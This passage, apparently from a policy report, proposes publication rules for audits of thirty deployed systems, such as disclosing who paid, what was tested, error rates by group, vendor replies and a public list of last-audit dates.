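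Publication rules can make both kinds of evasion harder. Each report should name the auditor, who paid, the version and threshold tested, how the auditor chose the cases, and the errors for each important group and decision. It should also include the back-check and the vendor's reply. The office can withhold details of a security flaw until the vendor has repaired it, but should set a date for releasing them.

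The office should also publish a list of all thirty systems with the date of each one's last audit. Journalists, patients and funders could then see which systems had no audit on record and ask their deployers about it. The list would cost almost nothing to maintain.
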